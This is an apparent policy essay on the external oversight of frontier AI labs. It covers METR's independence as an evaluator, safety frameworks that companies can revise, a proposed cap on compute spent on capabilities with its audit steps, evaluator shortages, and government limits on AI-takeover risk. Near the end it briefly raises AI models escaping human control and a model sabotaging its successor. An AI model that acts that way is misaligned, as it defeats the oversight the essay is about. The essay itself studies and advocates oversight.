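*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares an office building with some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. The criticism of METR's authority is hard to answer, but the reviews so far are some evidence of its independence, since a captured reviewer would hardly have called the report far from adequate.

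Money can influence evaluators too. METR has traditionally not charged companies for its evaluations, and in August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months. Other evaluators have closer commercial ties to the industry. Apollo sells monitoring software, and Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, invested in the start-up Goodfire in 2025. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has a large business helping clients use Claude. Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

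A company's power to choose or dismiss its auditor may be a bigger problem than the fact that it pays the auditor. American banks pay for much of their own supervision through compulsory fees, but they can't dismiss an examiner whose findings they dislike. Before the 2008 crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

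Legal powers don't guarantee good supervision either. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, 31 of its supervisors' warnings were still open, and the Federal Reserve concluded that the supervisors had not pushed hard enough for the bank to fix its problems. Bank examinations are also secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to notice such failures in time, and METR's arrangement is better in this respect.

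### Safety frameworks that companies can rewrite

Companies' own safety frameworks began closer to rules. They contain if-then commitments. If a model reaches a certain ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, the company must have certain safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 required the company to restrict a model if it couldn't provide the safeguards needed for the model's abilities.

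OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a similar structure but allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI describes outside testing as a supplement to its own evaluations under the framework.

Anthropic went further in version 3 of its policy, in early 2026. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, criticised the new version for abandoning the company's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Calvin also objected to a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework", which he said placed no binding limits on models that Anthropic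 uses only internally. California's SB 53 holds large developers to the frameworks they publish, so a company that can choose a weak framework can largely decide its own legal duties.

Companies can have a practical reason to revise these commitments. An if-then commitment needs a test that shows when the "if" has come true, and it stops working when the test does. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, points out that the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, so they can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one.

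But Anthropic is revising limits that apply to itself. Its August report lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had written the threshold, changed it and judged whether its own models had reached it. An outside body with power over even one of those steps would make the commitment more credible.

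IFP, an American think tank, proposes applying the if-then structure to public policy. Experts would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as developing new uses for existing models.

### A cap on research computing

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes to making its AI more capable. This looks like a return to one simple number. Unlike a cap on pretraining loss, the limit would also cover reinforcement learning and the search for better methods. The company could still use its remaining chips to serve customers or study safety.

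In their illustration, work on capabilities falls from 66% to 20% of a company's computing, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Their main estimate uses a stricter cap of 15%. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that this cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent disaster, and would use it to set up a more durable policy.

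A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Cutting the share from 66% to 15% leaves a company with less than a quarter of its former research computing. But the cap limits a share and not an amount. If the company's total computing power grows fourfold a year, the rate that Kumar and Manning assumed for the industry, then after t years its research computing is

0.15 × 4ᵗ

of its original total. This gets back to 0.66 after about thirteen months, although without the cap it would have grown further by then.

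The number is simple, but finding out whether a company complies takes four steps:

1. The company logs every job its chips run, with details such as who started it, which chips it used and for how long.
2. It converts the hours on different chips to a common unit. AI systems and people then sort the jobs by whether they contribute to capabilities.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of a random sample of projects from outside the capabilities category.
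4. An independent auditor verifies the figures.

Sorting the jobs requires the most judgement. Dean and Larsen count any work with a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety, and they admit that a crisp definition is hard to give. For example, a better way to get a model to follow instructions may make it both safer and more useful. One auditor could call this safety research, while another could put it under the cap.

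Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method would work against a company determined to cheat. Executives might lie, employees might hide work from their own managers, or the company might describe its research in its own favour without lying outright. They argue that auditors could limit the error to about 6% with additional checks. If that means 6% of a company's total computing, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, or 40% over the cap. They published quickly and say they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

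An earlier plan from the same group, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, tries to reduce the need for sorting. It suggests that companies use at least 70% of their computing for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results and code they publish, with limited exceptions. A company could still disguise capabilities research as safety research, but it would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. Auditors would mostly check whether the company had published the work, which is easier than deciding what the work was for. However, companies may avoid using their best methods in research they have to publish, which may make the safety work less relevant to their strongest models.

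### Scarce experts and slow reviews

Close evaluation takes a lot of skilled work. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI uses six people for four months, or two person-years, to investigate one kind of risk. At that rate, reviewing the 165 models that Kumar and Manning expect to exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028 would take 330 person-years. Few people have the necessary experience, and companies and evaluators compete to hire them. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect what the public hears about two of the leading developers.

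Reviews also arrive late. Anthropic published its August report a month after the date it covered. METR's verdict on misalignment came 97 days after that date, and its verdict on automated research came 113 days after it. The delay does little harm if the risk really was low, but a developer can train and start using a new model in that time. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* mentions that the trust that helps govern Anthropic could also have requested an external review of the company's report but had not.

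Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is too early to talk of auditing because the companies' claims are still too vague to verify. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra (2026) therefore argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should act more like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Companies could then copy each other's safety methods, and outside researchers could help set standards. Readers could also tell a careful evaluator from one that favours the company, which is probably the best protection against capture. The heavy redactions in METR's November assessment, six weeks after Cotra's article, show how difficult it is to publish evidence when the most useful evidence is also commercially valuable.

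The AI Futures Project would eventually go beyond advice and let the government set a maximum level of risk. Several independent assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would use a weighted average. In an example with three companies over 18 months, the limit is about 1% per company per month. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

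1 − (1 − p)⁵⁴,

where p is the monthly risk and 54 is the number of company-months. That gives about 42% when p is 1%, which the group acknowledges is enormous, though it compares this with 75% at full speed. If the assessors were wrong and the true risk was 2% a month, the chance would be 66%, and most of the benefit would be gone. Nobody has shown that experts can estimate such a risk to within a factor of two.

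The group still considers this the best regime if a government can run it well. A cap on research computing slows every company by the same formula, regardless of the precautions it takes. Assessors could instead reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design, or require it to withdraw a model that had tried to sabotage its successor. They could also allow faster progress when the evidence of safety is strong.

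The same freedom makes abuse hard to prove. A government could pressure assessors to punish a company it disliked, and the company would struggle to show that the assessors' estimate was biased. Officials could take bribes to ignore a breach of a computing limit, but the records would contradict the official account. Members of a blockchain's emergency council act in public, whereas a risk assessor may rely on evidence that nobody else can see. The AI Futures Project would therefore begin with simpler measures, such as a temporary pause or limits on how companies use their computing power, and introduce risk limits only once capable assessors exist.
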